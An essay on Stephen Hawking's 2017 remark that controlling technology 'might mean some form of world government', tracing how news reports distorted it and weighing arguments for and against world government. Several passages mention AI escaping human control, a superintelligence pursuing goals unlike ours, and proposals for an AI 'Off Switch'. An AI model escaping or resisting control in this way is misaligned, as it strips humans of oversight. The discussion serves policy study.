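# Stephen Hawking's 2017 remark that controlling technology might need "some form of world government"

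## What Hawking said to The Times

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a British theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge. Physicists knew him for the idea that black holes give off radiation, and most other people knew him for his book *A Brief History of Time*. In his later years he warned the public, often and in strong terms, that nuclear war, engineered viruses, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. In March 2017 he told The Times of London that people had to spot such threats more quickly, that this "might mean some form of world government", and that such a government "might become a tyranny".

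A world government, in the strict sense, is a single political authority over all humankind that can make law and enforce it on every state. Global governance is the looser system of treaties, agencies and shared rules through which sovereign states handle common problems. Hawking did not say which he meant. His words were much more tentative than several headlines in which he called for a world government, in one case to stop a robot uprising. The dangers he named in the remark did not include AI.

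### The occasion

On 6 March 2017 the City of London gave Hawking its highest honour, the Honorary Freedom, at a ceremony in the Guildhall. His Cambridge research centre's report, *Stephen Hawking receives Honorary Freedom of the City of London* (Centre for Theoretical Cosmology), mentions a keynote speech, followed by answers to questions from students at the City's schools. James Tumbridge, who took part in the ceremony, recalled that the speech touched on Hawking's early childhood in London and on his father, who had also been a Freeman. Neither account mentions world government. Hawking made that remark in a separate interview with The Times, which marked the award, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stephen Hawking calls for 'world government' to stop a robot uprising*.

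The interview was out by the early afternoon of 8 March, when Sulleyman (2017) quoted it in the Independent article *Without a 'world government' technology will destroy us, says Stephen Hawking*. Other papers followed within a day or so, and the remark is known from these reports. Where their quotations overlap, they match word for word apart from American spelling. Since all the reports drew on one article, the agreement shows only that they copied The Times accurately, but that is enough to make the wording fairly reliable.

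The Pakistani paper The Express Tribune ran the fullest version on 9 March, under the title *Technological advancements may destroy human race, warns Stephen Hawking*. In it, The Times described Hawking's office, with its photographs of him with the Pope and from his appearances in *The Simpsons*, and brought up the Nobel Prize he had never won. Hawking talked about looking for traces of his black-hole radiation in gravitational waves from the early universe. He listed the presidents and popes he had met and said that he still hoped to fly into space with Virgin Galactic. "It is a great time to be alive," he said. His remarks on world government were two short sentences in the middle of a friendly profile, and nobody should expect a worked-out proposal from them.

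### The remark in order

The quoted passage has nine sentences. The first four are about aggression:

1. Aggression has been useful since civilisation began, because it has "definite survival advantages".
2. Darwinian evolution has "hard-wired" it into human genes.
3. Technology has now advanced so fast that "this aggression may destroy us all by nuclear or biological war".
4. People need to control the instinct they have inherited "by our logic and reason".

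The other five are about what to do:

5. "We need to be quicker to identify such threats", and to act on them in time.
6. "This might mean some form of world government."
7. "But that might become a tyranny."
8. All of it might sound "a bit doom-laden", but he was an optimist.
9. He thought that humanity would "rise to meet these challenges".

In sentences 1 to 4, Hawking makes a familiar evolutionary argument. A trait that helped in one environment stays in the genes after the environment has changed, and then it does harm. An aggressive person with a spear could kill a few neighbours, but one with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases could kill everyone. On this account, the danger lies in people, and technology only multiplies it. The remedy in sentence 4 is for people to think before they strike, with no mention yet of any institution.

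Hawking mentioned world government only in sentence 6, and he gave it a fairly narrow purpose. "This" refers to sentence 5, so the government would be a means of noticing threats early and acting before they "get out of control". He said nothing about abolishing armies or sharing out wealth, which advocates of a world state have often wanted from it. He also hedged the suggestion with "might" and "some form of".

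"Some form of world government" could mean anything from a stronger United Nations to a full world state. Hawking's fear in sentence 7 that it might become a tyranny suggests something nearer the stronger end. A treaty or an advisory panel could hardly become a tyranny, because a tyranny has to be able to force people to obey it. So Hawking was probably thinking of a body with powers of enforcement, even if he had no particular design in mind.

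Sentence 7 is also a bare version of what can be called the tyranny objection, the argument that a world government could turn oppressive and that nobody outside it could then resist it or offer refuge. Hawking gave only the first half. He said that a world government might be needed and that it might become a tyranny, but not how likely he thought tyranny was or whether the risk was worth running. His optimism in sentence 9 rests on the human race rather than on a world government, and the "challenges" he expected it to cope with could well include avoiding tyranny.

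### Which threats?

The only dangers Hawking named in these nine sentences are nuclear war and biological war. The papers mention AI between sentences 4 and 5, in text that does not quote him.

The Express Tribune wrote that Hawking remains hopeful despite concerns about "mass species extinction, uncontrollable artificial intelligence and catastrophic global warming". It put this list in quotation marks but credited it to The Times ("the newspaper reports"), not to Hawking. Other writers put similar concerns at the same point in their articles, in their own words. The International Business Times mentioned man-made climate change, then joked about humans building pyramids for "robot pharaohs". *Stephen Hawking Says Human Nature Might Finally 'Destroy Us All'* (Abramson, 2017) mentioned AI supplanting humans and environmental issues. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution mentioned climate change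 and the rise of AI.

Four writers are unlikely to have hit on AI and the environment independently, so The Times very likely mentioned both at about this point. Their agreement doesn't show who raised them. Hawking may have talked about AI in a passage that the reporter condensed to a phrase. Or the reporter may have compiled the list from Hawking's earlier warnings, as background, or used it in a question. Nearly every item has an alarming adjective, so the list reads more like a journalist's summary than like the plain sentences on either side. That is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the Express Tribune's attribution, so "uncontrollable artificial intelligence" is best treated as The Times's phrase.

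This matters because sentence 5 refers to "such threats". If it directly followed sentence 4, the threats would be nuclear and biological war, and the remark would have nothing to do with AI. The Washington Examiner's *Stephen Hawking floats a 'world government' to protect humanity from dangerous tech* (2017) roughly follows this reading and discusses ever more powerful weapons. If Hawking was instead answering a question about extinction, AI and warming, or had just commented on them himself, then AI was one of the threats he meant.

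Two details in sentence 5 support the broader reading. The call to be quicker to "identify" threats makes more sense for dangers that are new or emerge gradually, such as an engineered virus or a machine whose abilities nobody has measured properly, than for nuclear war, which governments have known to be a threat since 1945. The phrase "get out of control" also fits AI and a warming climate at least as well as it fits war.

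A difficulty with the broader reading is that the first four sentences blame inherited aggression, and Hawking did not usually explain the danger of AI that way. In 2015, answering questions from the public on Reddit, he said, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He worried that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work, would be very good at achieving its goals, and that we would be in trouble if those goals differed from ours. In the same article that carried the 2017 remark, Sulleyman quoted him comparing humans to ants whose hill is flooded by a hydroelectric dam. The person who builds the dam doesn't hate the ants; they are just in the way. Such an accident requires no aggression from the machine or its builders. Global warming doesn't fit the diagnosis either, because Hawking attributed it to people wanting cars, travel and a higher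 standard of living.

He did sometimes describe AI as a tool of human aggression. At the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge in October 2016, he warned of "powerful autonomous weapons, or new ways for the few to oppress the many", the International Business Times reported. AI of that kind belongs naturally with nuclear and biological weapons. But in the same speech he also raised a different problem, that AI could develop a will of its own that conflicts with ours.

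"Such threats" most likely meant a loose group of global dangers that included AI. The Christian Science Monitor guessed more narrowly that Hawking was "more likely alluding to" AI that becomes hyper-powerful and escapes human control, but none of the nine sentences singles out AI. If AI is among the threats, Hawking's account of aggression explains only part of his worry.

### What he said at other times

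Hawking had made the first half of the remark, almost point for point, in February 2015, but without the world government. He was meeting a guest of London's tourism campaign at the Science Museum when someone asked which human shortcoming he would most like to change. VisitBritain used his answer as the title of its press release, *The human failing I would most like to correct is aggression*. According to a report reposted on the site TRANSCEND, he said aggression may have had a "survival advantage in caveman days", when it won people food, territory or partners, but now threatens everyone. Live Science's *Stephen Hawking* adds that he said a major nuclear war would be the end of civilisation and possibly of the human race.

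Hawking later suggested a different way to deal with aggression. In a passage that Fortune (2018) quoted from his last essays, he was sure that people would learn within this century to modify "both intelligence and instincts such as aggression" by changing their genes.

Hawking warned about AI from 2014 until his death, though his tone varied. In December 2014, when asked about new software for his speech system, he told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" (*Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). In his 2016 Cambridge speech, reported by the International Business Times, he expected powerful AI to turn out either wonderfully or disastrously for humanity. He said much the same at the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2017, adding "We just don't know" (Detrick, 2017, *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty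 or Kill Us All*). At about that time, he told Wired that he feared AI "may replace humans altogether", which the World Economic Forum (2018) quoted after his death. None of these warnings, as reported, included a call for a world government.

The longest statement of his views is the posthumous *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, which colleagues, family and his estate completed from his archive of speeches, interviews and essays. Hawking (2018) called nuclear war "still probably the greatest threat to humanity", but elsewhere in the same chapter he ranked an asteroid strike first and described runaway climate change as more immediate. He doesn't seem to have kept a fixed ranking, which is another reason not to read "such threats" as referring to any single one. In the chapter on AI he repeated the point about competence and the ants. He also wrote that some people expect humans to stay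 in command of technology for a decently long time, but that he, though well known as an optimist, was "not so sure".

In the book, Hawking proposed ordinary remedies. He wanted research into how to keep AI under control, an early stop to the arms race in autonomous weapons (he noted that the UN was debating a treaty to ban them), and cuts in carbon emissions beyond those in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. In the closing chapter he asked for "the best possible practice and management" of AI. These measures amount to global governance at most, and he never proposed a world government in the chapters on survival, space and AI.

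The closest Hawking came to the idea of world government in his public messages was a remark about attitudes. In *'We are all time-travellers'*, Hawking (2015) told an audience at the World Economic Forum that "we must become global citizens" and that the only borders are in how people see each other. That view is compatible with a world government, but equally with leaving every existing state in place.

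Hawking's White House lecture of 6 March 1998, *Science in the Next Millennium*, is more revealing. He predicted that people would redesign human DNA. Many would want to ban this, he said, but he doubted that they could prevent it. Genetic engineering of plants and animals would go ahead for economic reasons, and sooner or later somebody would extend it to people. He said, "Unless we have a totalitarian world order, someone will design improved humans somewhere." He added that he wasn't recommending this, only saying that it was likely to happen.

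Hawking made the same point in Cambridge a year later, according to BBC News' *Hawking predicts 'GM humans'* (1999), and the sentence appears again in *Brief Answers*. He said something similar about biological weapons in an earlier interview quoted in Machine Design's *A brief future of time*. He pointed out that nuclear weapons need large facilities, but anyone can do genetic engineering in a small laboratory, and "You can't regulate every lab in the world".

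Hawking had already linked worldwide control of technology to tyranny in 1998, but his view of the link had changed by 2017. In 1998 he thought only a totalitarian order could enforce the ban, and he assumed there would be no such order and therefore no ban. In 2017 he thought a world government might be able to control technology without being a tyranny, at least at first, but might become one later.

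## How news reports changed the remark

The Times published the interview on Tuesday 7 March 2017, according to Boston 25 News, and some outlets focused more on another of Hawking's answers. Hawking, a Labour supporter, had called the party's leader, Jeremy Corbyn, "a disaster" who should step down. The Irish News (2017) devoted an article to that comment and the black hole jokes that followed on Twitter, without mentioning world government. HuffPost UK combined the two answers. It joked that humanity's hope might lie in a world government "so long as it's not headed by Jeremy Corbyn", then presented Hawking's opinion of Corbyn as his view on who should lead that government. It also printed his sentences about world government in full.

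Other outlets changed the remark more. The table below compares eight reports, including four not yet mentioned: *Prominent physicist says world government needed to save humanity*, from the conservative American site TheBlaze; *Stephen Hawking calls for 'world government' to stop robot apocalypse*, from the Russian state broadcaster RT; *Why Stephen Hawking Thinks a World Government Is the Solution*, from Nature World News; and Galeon's *Stephen Hawking warns AI could replace humanity*, which the World Economic Forum republished from the technology site Futurism.

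| Outlet | Date (2017) | Headline | Is world government still only a "might"? | Tyranny warning? | Danger named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Independent (Sulleyman) | 8 March | "Without a 'world government' technology will destroy us, says Stephen Hawking" | No: "could be ideal for the job" | Yes | Technology; nuclear and biological war; AI as background |
| Washington Examiner | 8 March | "Stephen Hawking floats a 'world government' to protect humanity from dangerous tech" | Yes | Yes | Nuclear and biological war |
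| Fortune (Abramson) | 9 March | "Stephen Hawking Says Human Nature Might Finally 'Destroy Us All'" | In effect: he "mused" about it | Yes | Nuclear and biological war, AI, the environment |
| The Christian Science Monitor | 9 March | "Stephen Hawking calls for 'world government' to stop a robot uprising" | In the article, not the headline | Yes | AI and "other global threats" |
| TheBlaze | 9 March | "Prominent physicist says world government needed to save humanity from future robot holocaust" | Only in a photo caption | Yes | AI and robots; nuclear and biological war in a quotation |
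| RT | Undated | "Stephen Hawking calls for 'world government' to stop robot apocalypse" | No: "the best solution" | Yes | AI; nuclear and biological war in a quotation |
| Nature World News | 3 April | "…World Government Is the Solution to the Threat of AI Invation" (sic) | Partly: "we need" one, later "may have to be created" | No | AI and robots |
| World Economic Forum (Galeon) | November | "Stephen Hawking warns AI could replace humanity" | No: "would be necessary" | No | AI |

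Six of the eight kept the warning about tyranny, but only three clearly presented world government as a mere possibility.

### The Independent's wording and its copies

Sulleyman quoted most of the remark but paraphrased Hawking's call to be quicker to identify threats, placing it near the top of the article. From Hawking's next sentence, "This might mean some form of world government", Sulleyman quoted only the last five words, and wrote that such a government "could be ideal for the job, but would itself create more problems".

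The paraphrase made Hawking sound both keener on a world government and surer of its faults than he was. It kept a hedge, "could", but applied it to a different claim. Hawking had said that acting early might require a world government, not that one would be good at the job, let alone ideal. He also thought only that one might become a tyranny, whereas "would itself create more problems" presents the problems as certain.

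The headline went further, changing Hawking's "may destroy us all" to "will destroy us" and presenting world government, one possible remedy, as the only way for humanity to survive. Hawking's optimism did not depend on a world government.

Hawking's phrase "some form of world government" can be attached to almost any verb, and these news reports each replaced his verb with their own. TheBlaze said it "would be needed", and RT said it was "the best solution". Futurism's *Stephen Hawking Finally Revealed His Plan for Preventing an AI Apocalypse*, an earlier piece than the one the World Economic Forum republished, called it "our best bet". By November, in Galeon, it "would be necessary".

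There is good evidence that TheBlaze copied from The Independent. It repeats word for word a sentence of Sulleyman's own prose, which says Hawking "believes we need to establish a way of identifying threats quickly". Both articles also contain the same typing error, opening the fragment about world government with a straight quotation mark and closing it with a curly one. TheBlaze's text credits the quotations to The Times and doesn't name The Independent.

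RT and Futurism probably worked from The Independent, or from something based on it. The evidence is weaker in their case but still fairly strong. RT wrote of identifying threats "before problems escalate", which is closer to Sulleyman's "before they have a chance to escalate" than to Hawking's "get out of control". It also followed Sulleyman's order: the interview, the tyranny warning, Hawking's 2015 answer on Reddit, then Elon Musk. Neither RT nor Futurism quotes anything from the interview that Sulleyman had not already quoted, which would be an odd coincidence if both writers had gone to The Times.

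The Washington Examiner, HuffPost UK, The Express Tribune and Boston 25 News all printed in full the two sentences that Sulleyman had shortened, so they must have had another source, presumably The Times. These four reports also best preserve Hawking's hedges. The site Osho News reposted Sulleyman's whole article with credit, changing only the headline, where it moved Hawking's name to the front.

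### Robots in place of war

Hawking probably had AI in mind as one of "such threats", so reporters had reason to mention it. But several were wrong to name only AI, or to describe a robot revolt, because the only dangers he named in the quoted remark were nuclear and biological war.

The Christian Science Monitor did not mention nuclear or biological war. It introduced Hawking as worried about AI "as well as other global threats" and began quoting him at "We need to be quicker to identify such threats", so a reader will take "such threats" to mean mainly AI. RT quoted him on war but added AI before and after the quotation, describing the threats as "posed by artificial intelligence" and the world government as one "that could supervise the developing power of AI". Even The Express Tribune, which printed The Times's longer list of dangers, unclearly summed up his advice as a call for governments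 to tackle "issues that reverse the effects of artificial intelligence".

Futurism made the strangest use of the passage. It quoted Hawking on inherited aggression and nuclear and biological war as his "rationale" for an international body to control AI. But the quotation doesn't mention AI, and human aggression is no reason to expect an "AI uprising". Futurism then reported that institutions working on "some form of governing body" already existed, such as the Partnership on AI (founded by technology companies) and a fund for research on AI ethics. It also mentioned a guidebook from the engineers' association IEEE. These bodies write guidelines and can't make law, so by this point "world government" had come to mean something much weaker than even a treaty.

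Hawking's earlier Reddit answer about AI and ants made it easier for news reports to present AI, rather than war, as the threat behind his 2017 remark. Sulleyman placed the answer just after the remark and gave its date, which is normal practice for background, but it added an argument about AI that the quoted interview lacked. Other writers were less careful with the date. TheBlaze's text introduced the answer as something Hawking had "said previously", but its photo caption put world government and "The real risk with AI" in consecutive sentences, as if he had said both on one occasion. The Washington Times (2017), in a column citing The Independent, dropped the date, wrote "He also said", and put the Reddit answer before the remark about world government, which made world government look like his solution to the risk from AI.

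Hawking didn't say in either statement that humanity needs a world government to control a superintelligence that could destroy it without meaning to. The two statements can be combined into that argument, and he may have thought something like it. The Reddit answer also fits badly with the headlines about robots, because an uprising implies rebels with a grievance and his point was that the danger doesn't come from malice. Futurism printed both the phrase "AI uprising" and Hawking's point about malice in the same article. TheBlaze misread the answer, explaining that robots might destroy us because "we program them poorly from our own incompetence", when Hawking was warning about the machine's competence.

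The story had changed in several ways by the time Nature World News reported it, less than a month later. Nature World News named Business Insider as its source for the interview and repeated comments that experts had given to The Christian Science Monitor, so the Monitor's story evidently reached it through Business Insider. In its report, the "robot uprising" had become a "robot invasion", and "such threats" had become "certain parts of the growth of AI". It called the interview a "speech" about humanity's future with AI, perhaps confusing it with the speech Hawking gave at the Guildhall. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had doubted that a divided world could "survive indefinitely", but the report had him saying that the odds of survival were getting slimmer.

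### The missing warning

TheBlaze and RT had the most alarming headlines, about a robot holocaust and a robot apocalypse respectively, but both quoted the sentence about tyranny. TheBlaze added in its own words that a world government might turn into a dictatorship.

Nature World News omits the warning about tyranny. The Monitor had included it, so either Business Insider or Nature World News left it out. Futurism's earlier article appears to have cut it deliberately. The article ends with Hawking's lines about sounding "a bit doom-laden" and being an optimist, which came straight after the tyranny sentence in the interview. The Independent and most of the fuller reports printed all three sentences together, so the Futurism writer had very probably seen the warning. The headline may help to explain the cut. It said that Hawking had "finally revealed his plan", and including his suspicion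 that the plan might end in tyranny would have weakened that claim.

The cut also changed the meaning of the remaining lines. In the interview, "All this may sound a bit doom-laden" refers to both the threats and the possibility of a tyrannical world government. In Futurism's version, it refers only to AI going wrong, and world government is presented as something positive.

Galeon, a Futurism writer, shortened this further in a November 2017 article that was mainly about a new interview with Wired. Galeon gave the March remark one sentence, writing that Hawking had said "an AI apocalypse was impending" and that a world government would be necessary "to control the technology". Hawking had not said that an apocalypse was impending. Galeon also left out his optimism, which the earlier Futurism article had kept. Galeon was probably summarising that article and not The Times, because the next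 sentence mentions Hawking's concern about middle-class jobs and his call to ban military AI, which also appear together in the earlier article.

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, republished the article with its standard notice that the views were "those of the author alone", so the sentence on its website was not the Forum's own statement. The sentence also misreported what Hawking had said.

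### Headlines and articles

Some of these reports misled only in the headline, and The Christian Science Monitor's is the clearest example. Its headline said Hawking "calls for" a world government against robots, but the article described his answer as "international action, and possibly world government" and quoted both "might mean" and "might become a tyranny". The article put too much emphasis on AI, but anyone who read the first few paragraphs would know that he was unsure. Galeon's headline, that AI could replace humanity, was a reasonable summary of the Wired interview, and the distortion was in the middle of the text. TheBlaze and RT exaggerated in both the headline and the text.

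Other outlets reported the remark accurately at the time. The Washington Examiner wrote that Hawking "cautiously floated" the idea, quoted the passage with its hedges and the warning, and identified the Reddit answer as a separate, earlier remark. It made one minor error, describing a person accidentally treading on an ant when Hawking's example was a dam. Boston 25 News wrote that a world government "might be necessary" and followed this immediately with the warning. Abramson paraphrased the idea in half a sentence, kept the warning about tyranny, and chose a headline about human nature, which is arguably closer to Hawking's main subject than world government is.

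Even in the least accurate articles, the quotations from the interview match those in the fuller reports, apart from spelling and punctuation. The writers changed the meaning of Hawking's remark by cutting sentences, adding verbs and placing other material next to it. The distortion is hard to catch by looking up the quoted phrase, because Hawking did say "some form of world government".

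## Does dangerous technology call for a world government?

Hawking's few sentences imply an argument for a world government, but he did not set it out. Other people have defended most of its steps since 1945. How strong the argument is depends partly on which institution "world government" means.

### Forms of world order

The political scientist Richard Falk, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), listed the minimum requirements for a world government in the strict sense. A third party would make binding decisions in every dispute between states, all states would disarm, a global legislature could enforce its laws, and there would be some central leadership.

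Global governance lacks a world government's power to force states to comply. The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter describes it as regulation "without coercion", in which networks of officials, regulators and judges cooperate across borders. A state that dislikes a rule can usually stay out or leave.

A single-purpose agency with powers of inspection lies in between. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material into weapons, but it cannot make law or punish anyone. A stronger agency might be able to shut a facility down. The philosopher Thomas Pogge has proposed a broader arrangement of this kind, in which world bodies make the final decisions on some matters and states on others.

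A singleton is a more abstract idea than a world government. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. A world government too weak to put down a rebellious member would not qualify.

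Scholars use "world government" loosely. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), some envision a formal world state and others a much looser system. Hawking's "some form of" could cover either, but he probably meant a body with enforcement powers, so a world government in the strict sense is the fairest test of his argument.

### The argument and its premises

The atomic bomb prompted the same argument seventy years earlier. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell spoke in the House of Lords about what Hiroshima and Nagasaki meant for humanity's future, and an entry on the EA Forum treats the speech as an early form of the case that Bostrom later made about dangerous inventions. Albert Einstein, who had favoured world government even before the bomb, wrote in 1946 that it should have "the sole disposition of offensive weapons". That year the United States proposed the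 Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear energy under international control. The plan would have created something closer to a powerful single-purpose agency than to a world government, and it failed too. The Soviet Union condemned Western schemes for world government as attempts to impose American capitalism, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb.

In Hawking's case, the reasoning needs six premises:

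1. People have inherited an aggressive instinct, and it leads to war.
2. Technology has made war, or some other human activity, capable of destroying civilisation.
3. Governments need to spot such dangers and act on them faster than they do now.
4. A world government would be faster than separate states.
5. Treaties and specialised agencies would not be enough.
6. A world government would remove more danger than it created.

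Hawking stated something close to the first three. He never asserted the last three, but without them his suggestion that controlling technology "might mean some form of world government" has little support.

Premise 2 is the easiest to accept, at least for nuclear war. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) extends it to technologies not yet invented. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but nobody knew that in advance. Bostrom's hypothesis is that some future level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and coordinating states. He considers this an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident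 that it is false.

### Aggression, fear and competence

Premise 1 is doubtful as an explanation of war. People inherit a capacity for violence, but brawls and wars have different causes. Rousseau thought that states make war and that individuals take part only as members of states. A conscript may feel no anger towards the enemy. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and none since, though their people's genes did not change.

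Fear between states is a better explanation. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, traced conflict to competition, distrust and the desire for glory. *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (2022) builds a modern case for world government on this, stressing that ordinary self-interest is enough to cause conflict when no common power protects anyone, even if nobody is evil. Bostrom gives the example of a weapon that favours whoever strikes first. Two governments that would both prefer peace might still attack, each because it expects the other to. Hobbes did not think that states needed a ruler above them, since states at war could still protect their subjects' livelihoods, but nuclear weapons have made that much less reassuring.

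The case for world government is stronger if the danger comes from states' fear of each other rather than from inherited aggression. A common authority could give states less reason to fear each other, but it could not remove an inherited instinct. Its officials would have that instinct too, which counts against giving them power over the whole world.

The argument needs a similar correction for AI, because Hawking saw the danger in AI's competence rather than malice. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe the danger similarly in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list four main risks from advanced AI: loss of control, misuse, war and a lasting authoritarian regime. Aggression is relevant to misuse and war, but it does not explain why an AI would escape control.

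Competition explains that better. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that companies and states racing each other have less room for caution. A company can race without wishing anybody harm, because it expects its rivals to go ahead anyway. So premise 1 should be that rivals who cannot trust each other to stop will take risks that none of them wants. That version covers AI as well as nuclear weapons.

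### Would a world government be faster?

Treaties are slow. Bostrom points out that someone has to explain why an agreement is needed, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions to carry it out. By the time the last hold-out is ready to join, an earlier supporter may have changed its mind. A world legislature could outvote the hold-outs. When the danger comes from states' own incentives, Bostrom calls the solution "trivial" under effective global governance, which could forbid every state to use the technology destructively.

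But a single authority can also be slow. The legal scholar Ilya Somin made this point about climate change in *Why We Don't Need World Government to Solve the World's Problems*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy. If the most populous countries oppose deep cuts in fossil fuels, they will have enough weight in any democratic world government to block the cuts. A government that ignored those countries would act faster, but only by being less democratic. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US drug regulator, which already had full legal authority, held its key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

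Fast decisions can also do harm. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier than the one the government reached, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse.

A world government would also take time to create. States that cannot agree on a treaty about one weapon are unlikely to agree more quickly to hand over their armies. Rousseau thought that only a revolution could bring about even a European federation, and that it might do more harm at once than it would prevent for ages. If the danger is a few years away, a world government would probably come too late or by force. The part of premise 3 about identifying threats does not require a government, because a scientific panel with good access to laboratories could do that.

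### Could treaties do the job?

Arms control without a world government has had mixed results. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) describes how, after the Baruch Plan failed, a group of technical and social scientists in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals, cultivated American policymakers and built links with Soviet scientists. Their work helped lead to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. The treaty required no world government, but the United States, as a sovereign state, was free to withdraw and did so in 2002. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. He also notes that decades of effort brought only limited disarmament, even though both superpowers accepted that the danger was real.

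Much depends on what inspectors can see. Making nuclear weapons requires large facilities, and training the most advanced AI has required many thousands of specialised chips. Barnett and Scher want to use this reliance on chips to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. They propose a single-purpose, though very intrusive, international agreement under which states would monitor chips and enforce the rules together.

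Engineered viruses are harder to control, because a small laboratory may be enough to make them. Bostrom argues that if individuals could easily cause mass destruction, states would have to watch their citizens closely enough to stop anyone who began preparing an attack. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. He argues that strong global governance would also be necessary, because a single state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps out of respect for privacy, would endanger all the others.

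A full world government would help most when everyone can see the violation but a powerful state refuses to stop. *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* uses Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an example, since other states condemned it but would not intervene. But they held back largely because they feared escalation, and a world police force would fear it too unless Russia had already given up its nuclear weapons. When the danger is hidden in small laboratories, a world government would help mainly by watching everyone, and people have most reason to fear a world government that does this.

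### The tyranny objection

Hawking himself doubted premise 6, as Immanuel Kant had in 1795. Kant preferred a federation of free states to one power ruling them all. He thought that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that a "soulless despotism" would crush "the germs of goodness" and finally collapse into anarchy. He was arguing against a universal monarchy. His ideal was a world republic, but he did not think it achievable in his time. The American philosopher John Rawls followed Kant two centuries later, predicting that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife.

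Kant expected a despotic world government to collapse. Modern technology makes that less certain, because a government with good surveillance can enforce its laws at any distance. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if security technology let it stop every internal challenge.

A world government would also have no other states outside it. When a single state goes bad, rivals may overtake or invade it, and its people may emigrate or see from happier societies nearby that life could be different. Bostrom observes that none of this would work against a bad singleton. Somin, who supports globalisation, makes the loss of emigration central to the Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government*, since people could no longer "vote with their feet". In a 2017 essay for FEE, an American free-market organisation, he ranked global despotism as the gravest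 danger of world government but the least likely. He thought less diversity and competition the most likely, followed by the loss of emigration.

The economist Bryan Caplan has made the most detailed case that world government could bring lasting totalitarianism. In a draft chapter excerpted on Econlib (2005), he examined why the main totalitarian regimes were so short-lived. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan concluded that totalitarian states are most vulnerable when power passes to new leaders. To keep up with freer rivals, they have to expose their future leaders to the outside world, and some of them lose faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so it would not need to take that risk.

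In the finished chapter, quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan also warned that exaggerated worries about doomsday might become the excuse for world government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat". He gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He called this guesswork and added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

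Caplan's theory rests on very few cases, and North Korea fits it badly. The ruling family has passed power from father to son twice, and the regime has not softened even though neighboring South Korea is free and much richer. Rival states therefore look like a weaker safeguard than Caplan suggests, and tyranny can last without a world government.

In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers advice group 80,000 Hours agrees with Caplan that the danger deserves attention, but considers his 5% estimate much too high because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be truly perpetual. Caplan's estimate was for regimes lasting a thousand years, not for ever, so some of this disagreement is only apparent. The group also thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk, though it is unsure how to balance the two.

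### Federal limits, narrow mandates and AI

One reply is to divide the power. Pogge's scheme would do this, and the political scientist Daniel Deudney has proposed a world federation built on mutual restraint, with no single hierarchy that a despot could take over. But every veto that protects a region from the centre can also delay action against a threat, so a safely divided world government may be hardly faster than the states it replaced. In Einstein's version, the centre would also hold all the offensive weapons, and it is hard to see who would make it respect the division.

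A world government could be given very limited powers. Bostrom's argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* supports only institutions that can settle the few disputes in which failure would devastate civilisation, such as arms races in weapons of mass destruction. They would need no say over trade, culture or taxes. This limit addresses most everyday complaints about world government well, but it is a weaker answer to the fear of tyranny, because a body strong enough to disarm a great power could probably widen its own mandate.

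Bostrom concedes much of this. He warns that global governance could create a "single point of failure", because a regime that fell to a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He gives no overall verdict, but argues that the possibility of a devastating invention adds a reason for stronger global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the invention's probability.

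Recent work on AI makes the worry about lock-in more concrete. Lock-in happens when a regime becomes so entrenched that it lasts for a very long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them. An army and a bureaucracy of obedient machines would remove that check, and in the extreme, one country, company or person could end up with nearly all the power in the world. A world government with such an army could outlast any popular revolt, but so could a single state or company that acquired one first. Declining to build a world government therefore would not by itself prevent lock-in.

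Central control over computing carries the same risk on a smaller scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, so that nobody can monopolise AI. Barnett and Scher want enough common control to switch off dangerous projects. They admit that somebody might abuse this control for authoritarian ends, but think careful design and multilateral enforcement can reduce the danger. They rate the risk of a bad lock-in as medium both under their plan and if governments continue to regulate lightly, and as high if the United States races to dominate AI alone. These ratings are their own judgements, but Barnett and Scher make a fair point that the alternative to central control also risks tyranny.

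### An example with invented numbers

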